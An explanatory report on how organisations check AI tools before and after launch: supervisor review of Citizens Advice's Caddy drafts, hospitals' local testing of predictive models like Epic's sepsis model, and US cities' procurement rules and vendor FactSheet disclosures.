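The best-known result, that Caddy cut the average phone call from eight minutes to four, is probably a misreading. It comes from a Sky News story, reposted as Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025). In i.AI's summary, four minutes is the time Caddy and the supervisor took to produce an approved answer. Stanford Law School also describes a fall in response time, from ten minutes to four, though it calls this 60% drop a 50% one.

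A call also includes identifying the problem and explaining the answer. If a 20-minute call contains an eight-minute wait for an answer, halving the wait shortens the call by only a fifth. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, talked about halving the length of the 100,000 conversations the UK tax authority has each day. A manager who planned staffing for calls half as long could end up with far too few people on the phones.

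### A supervisor with 100 drafts

Suppose advisers send Caddy 100 questions a day and 80 of its draft answers are acceptable. Because nothing marks the other 20 as bad, the supervisor has to read all 100 to find and correct them.

If reading a draft takes two minutes and correcting a bad one takes another six, the day's work takes 320 minutes (100 × 2 + 20 × 6). Answering all 100 questions from scratch at six minutes each would take 600, so Caddy saves the supervisor 280 minutes. But a supervisor who opens the links and checks each claim might need five minutes per draft, which would bring the total to 620 minutes, slightly more than without Caddy. In this example, Caddy saves time only if reading and checking a draft takes less than 4.8 minutes, or 80% of the time needed to answer from scratch.

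Even the quicker version may not save the supervisor time, because advisers used to look up some answers themselves. If they handled half of the 100 questions that way, the supervisor spent 300 minutes on the rest. Caddy would add 20 minutes to the workload of the most experienced person in the office, though advisers would still save time and clients would get answers sooner.

Corrections also vary in how long they take. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes two pilots at another UK charity, in which AI drafted over 500 letters confirming the advice a client had received. Just over 45% were ready to send unchanged, well below Caddy's 80%, but another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. A charity considering a drafting tool should therefore measure how long corrections take as well as how many drafts need them.

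The number of errors that reach advisers depends on how many the supervisor catches. The middle column below assumes that exactly 20 of the 100 drafts are faulty.

| Share of faulty drafts the supervisor catches | Errors passed on if 20 drafts are faulty | Errors passed on if the supervisor sent back 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |

The right-hand column is closer to what the trial measured. Supervisors approved 80% of the drafts, but this rate reflects their decisions and is not an independent measure of quality. A supervisor who approved every draft without reading it would give Caddy a score of 100%. If the 20 drafts sent back out of every 100 were only half of the faulty ones, then 40 were faulty and supervisors approved the other 20.

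Advisers and supervisors also made mistakes before Caddy. If they used to get 8 answers in 100 wrong, letting 4 through is an improvement. One of the standard measures in i.AI's evaluation post is accuracy compared with a human doing the same task, but the published results for Caddy don't include that comparison. i.AI could have made it by having experts grade answers from both groups without knowing which group each answer came from.

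### Why approval allows an earlier launch

When a supervisor reviews every answer, the error rate is the share of drafts that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that the supervisor misses. If 20% of drafts are wrong and the supervisor misses 5% of those, the error rate is 1% (0.2 × 0.05), compared with 20% without review. People's Law School reported roughly the same 1% rate for Beagle+ after ten months of further work.

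A charity can therefore launch with much less evidence about the AI system, provided it has good evidence about the reviewer. It needs to know that the reviewer can recognize a wrong answer on every subject the system covers and has time to read every draft properly. It should also check that the software never releases a draft before the reviewer approves it. Most advice charities already have people who review trainees' work, so they have some relevant experience.

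By approving or rejecting drafts, supervisors also test the system during their normal work. At 100 questions a day, they would judge 1,000 drafts answering real questions in two working weeks. That is over ten times as many as the 91 test questions that Alaska's court staff found too slow to grade. The charity can also switch the system off at any time and go back to asking supervisors directly.

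The case for launching early is stronger when people can't get help at all. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports that 51% of the advice organizations that answered its member survey had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity. Some of those people will ask a general chatbot instead. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, a response to a financial services review, reports that the financial advice people get this way lacks nuance.

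### Tired and overloaded reviewers

All of this depends on the supervisor reading carefully, and there are good reasons to doubt that people can keep doing so. Four out of five drafts are fine, and the faulty ones are just as fluent. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough, which psychologists call *automation bias*. The problem probably gets worse as the system improves. If 98% of drafts are right, a supervisor who approves them all unread may go weeks without hearing of a mistake.

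Time pressure makes careful reading harder. At the 3.2 minutes per draft assumed above, 20 questions in a busy hour would take 64 minutes to review. The supervisor falls behind while clients are on the phone, and skimming is the easiest way to catch up. The pilot did have delays, and some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves.

Drafts that are mostly right are probably the hardest to review. In Medguard, another i.AI project, experts reviewed an AI system's advice on medicines in 277 cases. The system detected every known prescribing problem, but it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. Its main weakness was reasoning about the individual patient's circumstances, according to i.AI's web page *Building better frontline services*. A Caddy draft with a similar fault could state the general rule correctly but miss the exception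 that applies to the client, and a supervisor who wasn't on the call would have little chance of noticing.

An error that the supervisor misses may also do more harm than the same error from a chatbot. Kyle said callers wouldn't know that the person helping them was using AI, so they have no reason to be more sceptical than usual. In the AdviceUK poll, 47% of UK adults said they would follow a free, independent advice service if an AI tool contradicted it, and only 12% would follow the tool. AdviceUK represents advice services and commissioned the poll, but it is plausible that people trust an adviser more than an AI tool.

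A charity can measure its supervisors' attention by planting errors. Someone writes 30 plausible drafts, each with one serious mistake, and adds two to the queue each working day for three weeks. The software must hold these drafts back even if the supervisor approves them. If the supervisor catches all 30, the miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 10% (1 − 0.05^(1/30) is 9.5%). The charity should tell supervisors about the test, but not which drafts are planted. Knowing about it will probably make them more careful.

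A simpler check is for a second supervisor to regrade 50 approved answers a month. If 4% of approved answers are wrong and the second supervisor spots every error in the sample, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one each month. But both supervisors can misunderstand a rule in the same way, so it would be worth having a specialist grade some of the sample.

### How far Caddy has spread and what became of the approval step

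In March 2025 Citizens Advice planned to introduce Caddy nationally that year, but the rollout has been slower. By mid-2026 Caddy was supporting more than 40 local offices, about a sixth of the network, and over 70 more were on the waiting list, according to *Building better frontline services*. Advisers gave Caddy a 90% approval rating, according to the same page, but this doesn't measure how many drafts supervisors accept.

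i.AI kept the approval step when it first took Caddy beyond the original charity. Andreas Varotsis, its head of AI capability, said this was meant to reduce the risk from hallucinations. The mid-2026 page has different wording and says that Caddy "routes responses for human checks when needed". This may just be loose writing, but it could also mean that some answers now reach advisers without a supervisor's approval.

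The second reading fits the charity's plans in early 2025. It was considering letting experienced advisers approve answers themselves. It also wanted to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without review, and perhaps later a version of Caddy for clients. One argument for self-approval is that the adviser has heard the whole call. But the adviser also has a client waiting, and asked Caddy because they were unsure of the answer. The bank of vetted answers would be safer, for the same reason that the first Beagle's prewritten replies were.

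Other organizations are also reconsidering how much review they need. The technology company dxw spent three months testing an assistant that helped specialists at England's Department for Education answer colleagues' questions. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* says the role of human review is changing as models match people on small parts of a job, but it still advises that users must be able to recognize inaccurate answers. dxw also found that the assistant seemed less useful when its documents covered many parts of a complex field, a description that largely fits Citizens Advice's work.

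Citizens Advice SORT has since built Sparky, a chatbot that answers the public's general energy questions at any hour. According to its entry in Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025), the charity had offered Sparky to 15 other offices and was discussing with the national organization how Sparky could become part of a client-facing Caddy. The entry calls Sparky "human-in-the-loop", a phrase the charity also used for Caddy, but here it means that the chatbot passes complex questions from vulnerable people to an adviser. The software therefore has to recognize which questions are complex and who is vulnerable. Caddy's trial provides no evidence on whether software can do that, because supervisors were supposed to see every draft.

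## Hospitals: who checks a purchased model before using it

A supervisor can read every draft that Caddy writes, but a hospital's software may update every patient's risk score many times a day. Nobody can check each score before a nurse acts on it, so the hospital has to decide in advance whether the model is good enough for its patients.

US hospitals make that decision with very different resources. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 67% are nonprofit and 20% are government-owned. Half have fewer than 100 beds, 40% are rural, and 29% are not part of a multi-hospital system. Nearly half of rural hospitals lose money, according to *Rural Hospitals and the AI Advantage* (2026) by the American Hospital Association, which represents hospitals. Many hospitals therefore lack money and specialists, as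 small charities do, but the association surveys hospitals every year on whether they test AI on their own patients' data.

### What a hospital learns from its own patients

A *predictive model* estimates the chance of an event, such as a patient developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Most hospitals that use such models get at least some of them from the company that supplies their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. *Local evaluation* means comparing a model's predictions with what happened to the hospital's own patients. A hospital can do this before launch by running the model without showing staff its alerts.

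Suppose a vendor's model catches 80% of sepsis cases in the vendor's data. A small hospital tries it on 2,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. During the day, nurses enter temperatures and blood pressures promptly, and the model flags 20 of 25 cases. At night, two nurses cover the whole ward and type up their readings at the end of the shift. The model therefore uses old readings and flags only 10 of 25 cases.

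| | Vendor's data | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sepsis cases | 200 | 50 |
| Cases flagged | 160 (80%) | 30 (60%) |
| Cases missed | 40 (20%) | 20 (40%) |
| False alarms | 180 | 195 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 13% |

The vendor's figure was true, but the hospital misses 20 cases instead of the 10 it would have expected. Its nurses also get more than six false alarms for every real one. The model wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in both places, but sepsis is rarer at the hospital, so more of the alerts are false. Differences between patients can also make the model less accurate. For example, some heart drugs slow the pulse and could hide a warning sign the model relies on.

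Epic, the leading supplier of hospital record systems, sells a sepsis model to many hospitals. Its first version scored 0.63 in an outside test, far below its advertised performance, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at four large health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 hospital stays. This version still produced many false alarms, and its performance varied so much between institutions that the study recommends local testing.

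Hospitals also need to check for *bias*, which here means that a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others. Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, described a well-known case to Tradeoffs (2025), a health policy podcast. An insurer used an algorithm that predicted patients' costs to find very sick patients who needed extra support. Black patients had less access to care, so their care often cost less, and they had to be much sicker than white patients to get the same recommendation. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs might not have exposed this fault, because the algorithm was predicting costs rather than illness.

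A thorough check therefore covers more than an accuracy score. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes the rules at UW Health, a large health system in Wisconsin. Its committee requires tests on UW Health's own data, even for vendors' models, and has clinicians review whether the model predicts the right outcome. The committee also considers fairness, cost-effectiveness and how often the model triggers an alert.

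### What hospitals reported in 2023

In January 2025, Nong and colleagues published one of the first national studies of local evaluation in *Health Affairs*, using survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

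Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test their models than those that relied on a vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in multi-hospital systems were also more likely to test. The researchers suggest that building a model and testing one take similar skills, so hospitals that buy models off the shelf are the least likely to know whether a model suits their patients. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists other reasons the researchers gave for skipping tests, including cost, a lack of financial incentives and a belief that testing isn't required.

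Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were also more likely to test them than hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong thinks the administrative uses deserve more attention. If a model predicts that a patient will miss an appointment, the clinic may double-book the slot, and a patient who does turn up gets five minutes with the doctor. Even UW Health's committee doesn't review models with no clear link to clinical care, such as one that predicts whether patients will pay.

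*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the same survey, found that 80% of hospitals had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy in 2023, and 63% had tested all or most. Nong's 61% is so close to 63% that it probably counts only hospitals that tested most of their models, in which case the other 39% includes some that tested a few.

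### Which hospitals improved by 2024

The share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose to 71% in 2024, and the share for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The breakdown by hospital type comes from Chang and colleagues. The testing columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI and, like the figures above, appear to count those that tested all or most of their models.

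| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI, 2023 → 2024 | Tested accuracy, 2023 → 2024 | Tested bias, 2023 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 53% → 59% | 61% → 65% | 41% → 52% |
| Medium (100 to 399 beds) | 75% → 80% | 64% → 75% | 47% → 61% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 90% → 96% | 65% → 74% | 45% → 61% |
| Rural | 48% → 56% | 57% → 60% | 37% → 50% |
| Urban | 77% → 81% | 65% → 75% | 47% → 61% |
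| Government-owned | 39% → 44% | 55% → 53% | 35% → 43% |
| Nonprofit | 75% → 80% | 60% → 72% | 38% → 55% |
| For-profit | 60% → 69% | 85% → 83% | 85% → 83% |
| Independent | 31% → 37% | 44% → 41% | 30% → 31% |
| Part of a system | 81% → 86% | 66% → 76% | 46% → 62% |

By 2024, the widest gap in accuracy testing was between independent hospitals and those in systems, apart from the for-profit gap discussed below. It grew from 22 percentage points to 35 in a year. Testing among independents fell from 44% to 41%, which may be chance, since only about 170 of them in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, but they clearly didn't improve as hospitals did overall. Size mattered less, probably because a 40-bed hospital in a large system can use the system's analysts.

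Independent hospitals were about as likely as system hospitals to use predictive AI without reporting that they had tested most of it, because fewer of them used it at all. The shares were about 22% of all independents (0.37 × 0.59) and about 21% of system hospitals (0.86 × 0.24). Nong told Tradeoffs that hospitals with few resources have "two bad choices," using tools they can't check or doing without tools that might help their patients.

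Hospitals have since adopted generative AI very quickly. About 32% had it built into their record system in 2024 (Everson, Nong and Richwine, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, 2025), and 61% did in 2025. Richwine and colleagues found that 32% of hospitals had a chatbot for patients in 2025, and that 83% of those got it only from sources other than their record system's supplier. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked whether hospitals had tested their generative tools, but Richwine and colleagues report only on adoption.

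### What "evaluated" can mean

The survey asks what share of a hospital's models have been "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". A rural hospital can truthfully answer "all" if its parent system tested each model on patients in a city 200 miles away. Such tests may account for some of the advantage that hospitals in a system have in the table, and they could miss the late-night readings in the earlier example.

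The question also sets no minimum standard. A hospital that compared 20 charts with the model's scores can give the same answer as one that analysed two years of records. The American Hospital Association (2026) form, like the 2025 form, has no questions about whether the accuracy test took place before launch, what the result was, or whether the hospital changed or rejected a model because of it. A hospital that launched a model despite a poor test result would therefore still count as evaluating its AI.

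For-profit hospitals, for example, reported testing for bias at the same rate as for accuracy in both years, although bias is harder to test because it requires enough cases in each group of patients. A few careful chains may run both tests on every model, or someone at head office may have given the same answers for dozens of hospitals.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals that used predictive AI answered "don't know" when asked whether they had tested their models for accuracy. Another 82% said they had tested at least a few, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person can't say whether anyone tested the models, a doctor on the ward probably can't either. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health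 Record Systems* that the share unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year.

Hospitals also tend to divide responsibility for testing. Chang and colleagues report that about three-quarters of hospitals using predictive AI named more than one group as accountable for evaluating it. A dedicated committee was named by 66%, department leaders by 60% and IT staff by 41%. This can add layers of checking, but it can also let each group assume that another has done the work. Nong had earlier interviewed staff at 13 academic medical centers, where arrangements ranged from a committee that reviewed every tool to one person who decided alone.

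About half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey. Huang and colleagues found that nonrespondents tended to be smaller, more rural and outside hospital systems. To compensate, researchers give more weight to the answers of similar hospitals that did respond, but this doesn't remove the bias if, among similar hospitals, those that neglect testing are less likely to respond.

The survey gives only weak evidence on whether testing affects launch decisions. Everson and colleagues looked at three practices: testing most predictive models for accuracy, testing most for bias, and monitoring most after launch. Among hospitals that did all three, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year, compared with 61% and 18% of those that did only one. Careful hospitals may have waited longer, but for-profit hospitals may also explain part of the difference, since they reported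 the most testing and few had started using generative AI.

These findings do not show whether testing made patients safer. Nong told Tradeoffs that she did not think her findings pointed to major clinical risks, because hospitals have quality and legal staff who oversee clinical care. That is plausible, but the survey has no data on patient outcomes to confirm it.

### Help for hospitals too small to test alone

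A very small hospital would struggle to test a sepsis model even if it had a statistician. Suppose it sees ten sepsis cases a year and the model flags six. A model that catches 80% of cases on average would flag six or fewer in about one year in eight, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the model was worse than advertised or the year was unlucky. In the earlier example, where the model flagged 30 of 50 cases, a model that catches 80% would do that badly only about one time in a thousand.

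Ten small hospitals could pool their records and have 100 cases within a year. Multi-hospital systems can already do this for their members. There is better evidence that hospitals use this form of shared testing than any other, although the survey doesn't show how much of the systems' testing is shared. Independent hospitals need an outside partner. Nong suggests copying the regional extension centers, which helped organizations with few resources adopt electronic records. The precedent is encouraging, although installing record software is a different job from testing a model.

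Newer efforts have a shorter track record. The University of Minnesota's MN-AIR Hub aims to provide research and resources on AI to health organizations across the state. A summary in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference* describes the hub asking health system leaders what they need, an earlier step than testing models for them. Richwine and colleagues also point to the Health AI Partnership, which has a network of participating sites, and to the federal Rural Health Transformation Program as a possible source of help. They give no figures on small hospitals using either to test a model.

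An independent assurance body could test a vendor's model on data from many hospitals and publish the results. The national survey wouldn't show how many hospitals rely on such a body, because its question about who is accountable for evaluation lists only people and committees inside the hospital or system. Small hospitals can also read published tests from similar places. For example, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Epic's model in two county emergency departments.

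The main objection to all of these services is that a model may pass elsewhere and still fail locally. Pooling results across hospitals can hide the failure. If a model catches 80% of cases at nine hospitals and 30% at the tenth, and each has ten cases, the pooled result is 75%, which would falsely reassure the tenth hospital.

Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor quoted by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, proposes that hospitals share the testing procedure instead of the result. Each hospital would follow the same written steps, or run the same software, on its own data. This answers the objection about fit, but someone at the hospital still has to run the test, and a hospital with only ten cases still has too little data for a reliable result. A sensible compromise is for an outside partner to write the procedure and analyse the pooled data, while each hospital sees its own results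 and looks into any that stand out.

Even a hospital with no partner can pull the charts of its last ten sepsis patients and check whether and when the model flagged each one. An alert that arrives after the doctor has started antibiotics counts as correct in an accuracy score but doesn't help the patient. Ten charts are too few to establish the model's error rate, but they may be enough for a nurse to notice a problem such as the night shift's readings reaching the model six hours late.

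## How US cities buy AI and what vendors tell them

A hospital can test a purchased model on its own patients before launch, but a city often has to sign the contract for a chatbot before its staff can try it. The staff therefore choose a chatbot mostly based on what the vendor tells them. As a result, much of a city's launch decision is made during *procurement*, the formal process by which an organization, usually a public one, buys goods and services.

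*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments, and a few worked in purchasing. The researchers also read the purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates they could obtain. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves.

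The researchers began with people they knew in four cities, who introduced them to contacts in three more. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents and only three for cities with fewer than 200,000, so the researchers warn that most local governments probably work differently. They also did not interview any vendors. Still, if a large city with a chief privacy officer struggles to get answers from a vendor, a township with a part-time IT contractor is unlikely to do better.

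### The six steps of a full purchase

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about parking permits and rubbish collection. A full purchase has up to six steps:

1. **Planning.** An employee identifies a use for the chatbot.
2. **Solicitation.** The city publishes a *request for proposals*, which describes what it needs, and vendors reply with detailed proposals.
3. **Review and award.** Staff score the proposals and choose a winner.
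4. **Contract negotiation.** The city and the vendor agree on the price and on what each must do.
5. **Legislation.** In some cities, the council votes on the contract.
6. **Deployment.** Staff or residents start using the chatbot.

In one city, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. Los Angeles schools also chose AllHere through a competitive tender. This standard procedure helps prevent corruption and gives a city several places to add questions about AI.

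Most cities still evaluated AI products with the questions they ask about ordinary software. IT staff checked whether a product was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. They rarely asked whether it worked, because buyers usually assume that developers have programmed software correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a payroll program, but a chatbot can meet all these criteria and still invent a parking rule. One interviewee's team had recently bought a chatbot service without considering hallucinations, and the risk of inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Vendors often left out basic information unless someone asked for it, and many city employees didn't know what to ask.

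Cities had to sign contracts before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall, and they often didn't renegotiate afterwards. After a system had caused harm, three interviewees regretted the terms they had agreed to. People's Law School could delay launching Beagle+ when it was 70% accurate because it had already seen the chatbot's answers. A city that first sees its chatbot's answers after signing can still refuse to launch, but it may have to pay for the chatbot anyway. It could avoid this by asking for a trial account during the review step, or by signing a short pilot contract that it can leave without penalty.

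Contracts also determine how much help a city gets later. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract entitled it to only five support calls, which a city could easily use up in the first week of a launch.

### Routes that skip the steps

Employees can also get AI systems without going through the full process, and each route leaves out some of the people who would normally check a purchase.

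| Route | How the city gets the system | What it can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase under a cost threshold | An employee pays with a city purchasing card | Competing proposals, negotiation and any council vote |
| Free tool | An employee signs up online and accepts the vendor's terms | Everything, and nobody else may know |
| Donation | A company, foundation or university gives the system to the city | Everything, unless the city also reviews gifts |
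| Another government's contract ("piggybacking") | The city adopts terms that the vendor agreed with someone else | Competing proposals and often negotiation |
| New feature | The vendor adds AI to software the city already uses | Everything, because the city bought the software before the feature existed |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by such routes. This is plausible because a monthly subscription takes minutes to buy, but they didn't count purchases, so the share is unknown. City employees may not know it either. One interviewee believed their city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues said it had.

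When a vendor donates a system to a city, key officials may not find out about it, even if the system has serious consequences. In 2018 the public learned that New Orleans police had been using Palantir software to decide where to send officers. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) explain in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* that because Palantir had donated the software, the city's rules didn't require the council to debate or approve it. Council members and other key officials didn't know about the arrangement.

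Several interviewees said vendors wouldn't let them opt out of new AI features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Cities found it much harder to disable AI features in software that their daily work depended on.

Piggybacking is probably the most useful of these routes for a small government. TXShare, a cooperative purchasing program run by a council of governments in north central Texas, advertises competitively bid AI contracts for more than 70 uses that other governments can join without a new request for proposals. A town without a purchasing department could save months of work this way. But a vendor's winning bid doesn't show that its chatbot will correctly answer questions about another town's parking rules, so each town that joins still has to test it.

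### Why price is a poor guide to risk

A purchasing director told Johnson and colleagues that cost thresholds exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. This works for most goods. If an employee buys a bad printer for $400, the city loses about $400, and a full review would cost more than that. But an AI system's price doesn't limit the harm it can do, because much of that harm falls on residents.

Suppose a city reviews only purchases above $10,000. One department pays $30 a month for a chatbot that tells residents whether they qualify for help with heating bills. At $360 a year, it goes live without review. Another department wants a $25,000 system that finds potholes in camera footage, and ten employees score the proposals. The chatbot could do more harm, because a wrong answer may stop a family that qualifies for help from ever applying, while a mistake by the pothole system may delay a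 repair.

Real prices are no better as a guide to risk. Slides by Johnson and colleagues compare a predictive policing tool that cost $50,000 with a facial recognition system that cost $1,045,843. The first raised concerns about racial bias in Los Angeles, and the slides list the second beside reports of wrongful arrests in Detroit. Under a $100,000 threshold, only the second would have counted as risky.

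Free tools can also expose residents' information. One city employee used a free transcription tool that could have sent residents' details or confidential city business to the vendor, which could have used them to improve its models.

*Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) describes a better way to sort purchases, taken from a handbook by a coalition of government agencies. Reviewers consider how severe the harm could be and whether the people affected can opt out. The heating chatbot could do serious harm, and residents couldn't avoid it if the city had also closed its phone line. A tool that corrects grammar in staff emails would need little or no further review.

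The best argument for cost thresholds is that a city can't fully review every purchase, but sorting purchases by potential harm also saves time, because a reviewer can approve low-risk tools quickly. An employee who did such reviews told colleagues, "If it's low risk, I'll approve it, and you'll be on your way tomorrow!"

### AI reviews outside the purchasing process

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate review for AI. An employee who wanted an AI system filled in a form or opened a support ticket, and trained IT staff considered what could go wrong. For a high-risk system, some cities then required rules for its use, public reporting or regular monitoring after launch. Because the review didn't depend on price, a city could apply it to free and donated tools too.

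Eslami and colleagues name Tempe, Arizona, and San José, California, as examples. Tempe's council adopted a policy in June 2023 that requires IT staff to review every AI acquisition. In San José, the chief privacy officer coordinates the review. Simpler versions could suit a small organization. One city added an AI checkbox to its purchasing software, which sent any request with the box ticked to a reviewer. Another kept a list of approved tools that staff could use without asking again.

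Reviewers can assess only the tools they hear about. In most of the cities, IT staff became involved only after a formal request for proposals had begun, so they missed anything bought with a payment card. One city sent employees an anonymous survey to find out what they were already using. It took care not to sound punitive, because staff who expect to get into trouble may not answer.

Reviewers also need the authority to stop a purchase. When a vendor told one IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she rejected the product. Her council had passed a policy that made the review compulsory and such an answer unacceptable. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards. A charity's director could give a reviewer similar authority with a one-line rule that no AI system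 goes live without that person's signature.

### The shared form and the shared contract terms

San José had trouble getting answers from vendors too. It founded the GovAI Coalition after companies hesitated to explain how their products handled privacy and data, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. About 50 agencies came to the first meeting in November 2023, and the coalition later wrote the handbook that Eslami and colleagues describe. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, and San José's council had approved making it an independent nonprofit.

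The GovAI Coalition's best-known product is its *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. A completed form is a *vendor disclosure*, a document in which a vendor describes its own system's data, testing and limits. The questions are good ones. They cover the data used for training and testing, current performance, the errors the system can make, whether any independent party has studied it, and whether customers can stay on the current model when the vendor updates it. An honest and current answer to the last question might have warned the National Eating Disorders Association that its vendor could change Tessa.

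The coalition mainly checks whether vendors have completed the FactSheet, not whether their answers are true. Supporters call the form a nutrition label for AI, a comparison that appears in both Carnegie Endowment (2024) and Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse*. Food labels are easier to verify and enforce, because a laboratory can measure the sugar in a cereal and regulators can punish a false label.

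The coalition also publishes a Vendor Agreement, a set of terms that a city can add to a contract. According to Johnson and colleagues, these terms require the vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, fix any problems that occur, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. A vendor that signs the agreement is contractually bound by these terms, whereas the FactSheet only records what the vendor says about its product. Most of the cities interviewed planned to adopt only the parts of the two documents that mattered most to them. Neither document helps when an employee buys a subscription with a card and accepts the vendor's terms.

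Ready-made forms are useful to small governments because many lack staff who know about AI, and the forms give them questions they might not have thought of. A shared form also makes it worth a vendor's time to answer. If a FactSheet takes 20 hours to complete at $75 an hour, it costs the vendor $1,500, half the revenue from a $3,000 sale to a small town. Spread over 50 customers, the cost is $30 each. Tech Policy Press reports that the coalition's members struggled to get completed forms when they asked individually and had more success as a group with a shared registry.

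The coalition also helps agencies find contracts to join, through Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub*. A town that joins another city's contract may get strong AI terms without hiring a lawyer, if that city negotiated them. Governments that join existing contracts often don't renegotiate, so a town may end up with no AI terms if the first city had none. It is worth checking for these terms before looking at the price.

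The registry may not include the vendor a town is considering. The GovAI Coalition's *Committees & Working Groups* page gives a goal of 100 FactSheets, but researchers who collected the completed forms in October 2025 analysed only 39.

### What 39 vendors disclosed

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how much a buyer could learn from those 39 forms. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific details), using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit. The team also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public agencies.

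Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for and where their limits lay, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. They did much worse on how they had trained and tested them:

| Subject | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Performance | 21 | 18 | 0 |

The 21 vendors with the lowest score on performance reported no results at all. Eighteen of them mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure for it. (That these 18 match the number of vendors who scored 2 is a coincidence.)

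The 22 and the 21 come from different questions on the same 39 forms, so adding them would count some vendors twice. The paper doesn't give the overlap, but between 4 and 21 vendors must have got the lowest score on both questions (the minimum is 22 + 21 − 39 = 4). The paper's summary sentence gives 22 for both subjects, one more than the detailed count for performance, but with either figure, over half of the vendors left a buyer with nothing to judge.

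A vendor may have tested its system even if it reported no results. These vendors chose to take part in a transparency scheme, so others may well disclose less. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement, although there is little room for disagreement when no performance figure is given at all.

Gaps in what vendors tell cities matter more for some products than for others. For a system that spots potholes, a buyer needs to know which streets the training pictures came from, because a model trained on smooth suburban roads may fail on old ones. For a chatbot that uses a rented language model and the city's own web pages, test results are much more informative than a list of training data.

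### A weak answer and a usable one

One vendor of an office chatbot wrote that its system "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests". This doesn't help a buyer, because "high" could mean 80% or 99%. Another office chatbot vendor reported that 79.5% of its system's answers were correct and addressed the question, against a target of 90%. This statement got a score of 2. The vendor didn't describe the test questions or say who graded the answers, but a buyer can tell that about one in five answers was wrong or didn't address the question, and that staff would need to check the answers.

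No vendor's answer on performance got a 3. For a chatbot that answers residents, a usable one might look like this invented example:

> In March we tested the current version on 300 questions chosen at random from two cities' phone records. City staff graded the answers. The chatbot answered 264 correctly, declined to answer 27 and got 9 wrong. Four of the wrong answers gave a false date or deadline.

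A city that expects 2,000 questions a month can estimate that about 60 answers will be wrong (9 ÷ 300 × 2,000), and that about 27 of them will contain a false date. The sample had only nine errors, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The city can use these estimates to decide whether to stop the chatbot from answering questions about deadlines, and it can ask the two cities whether they agree with the figures.

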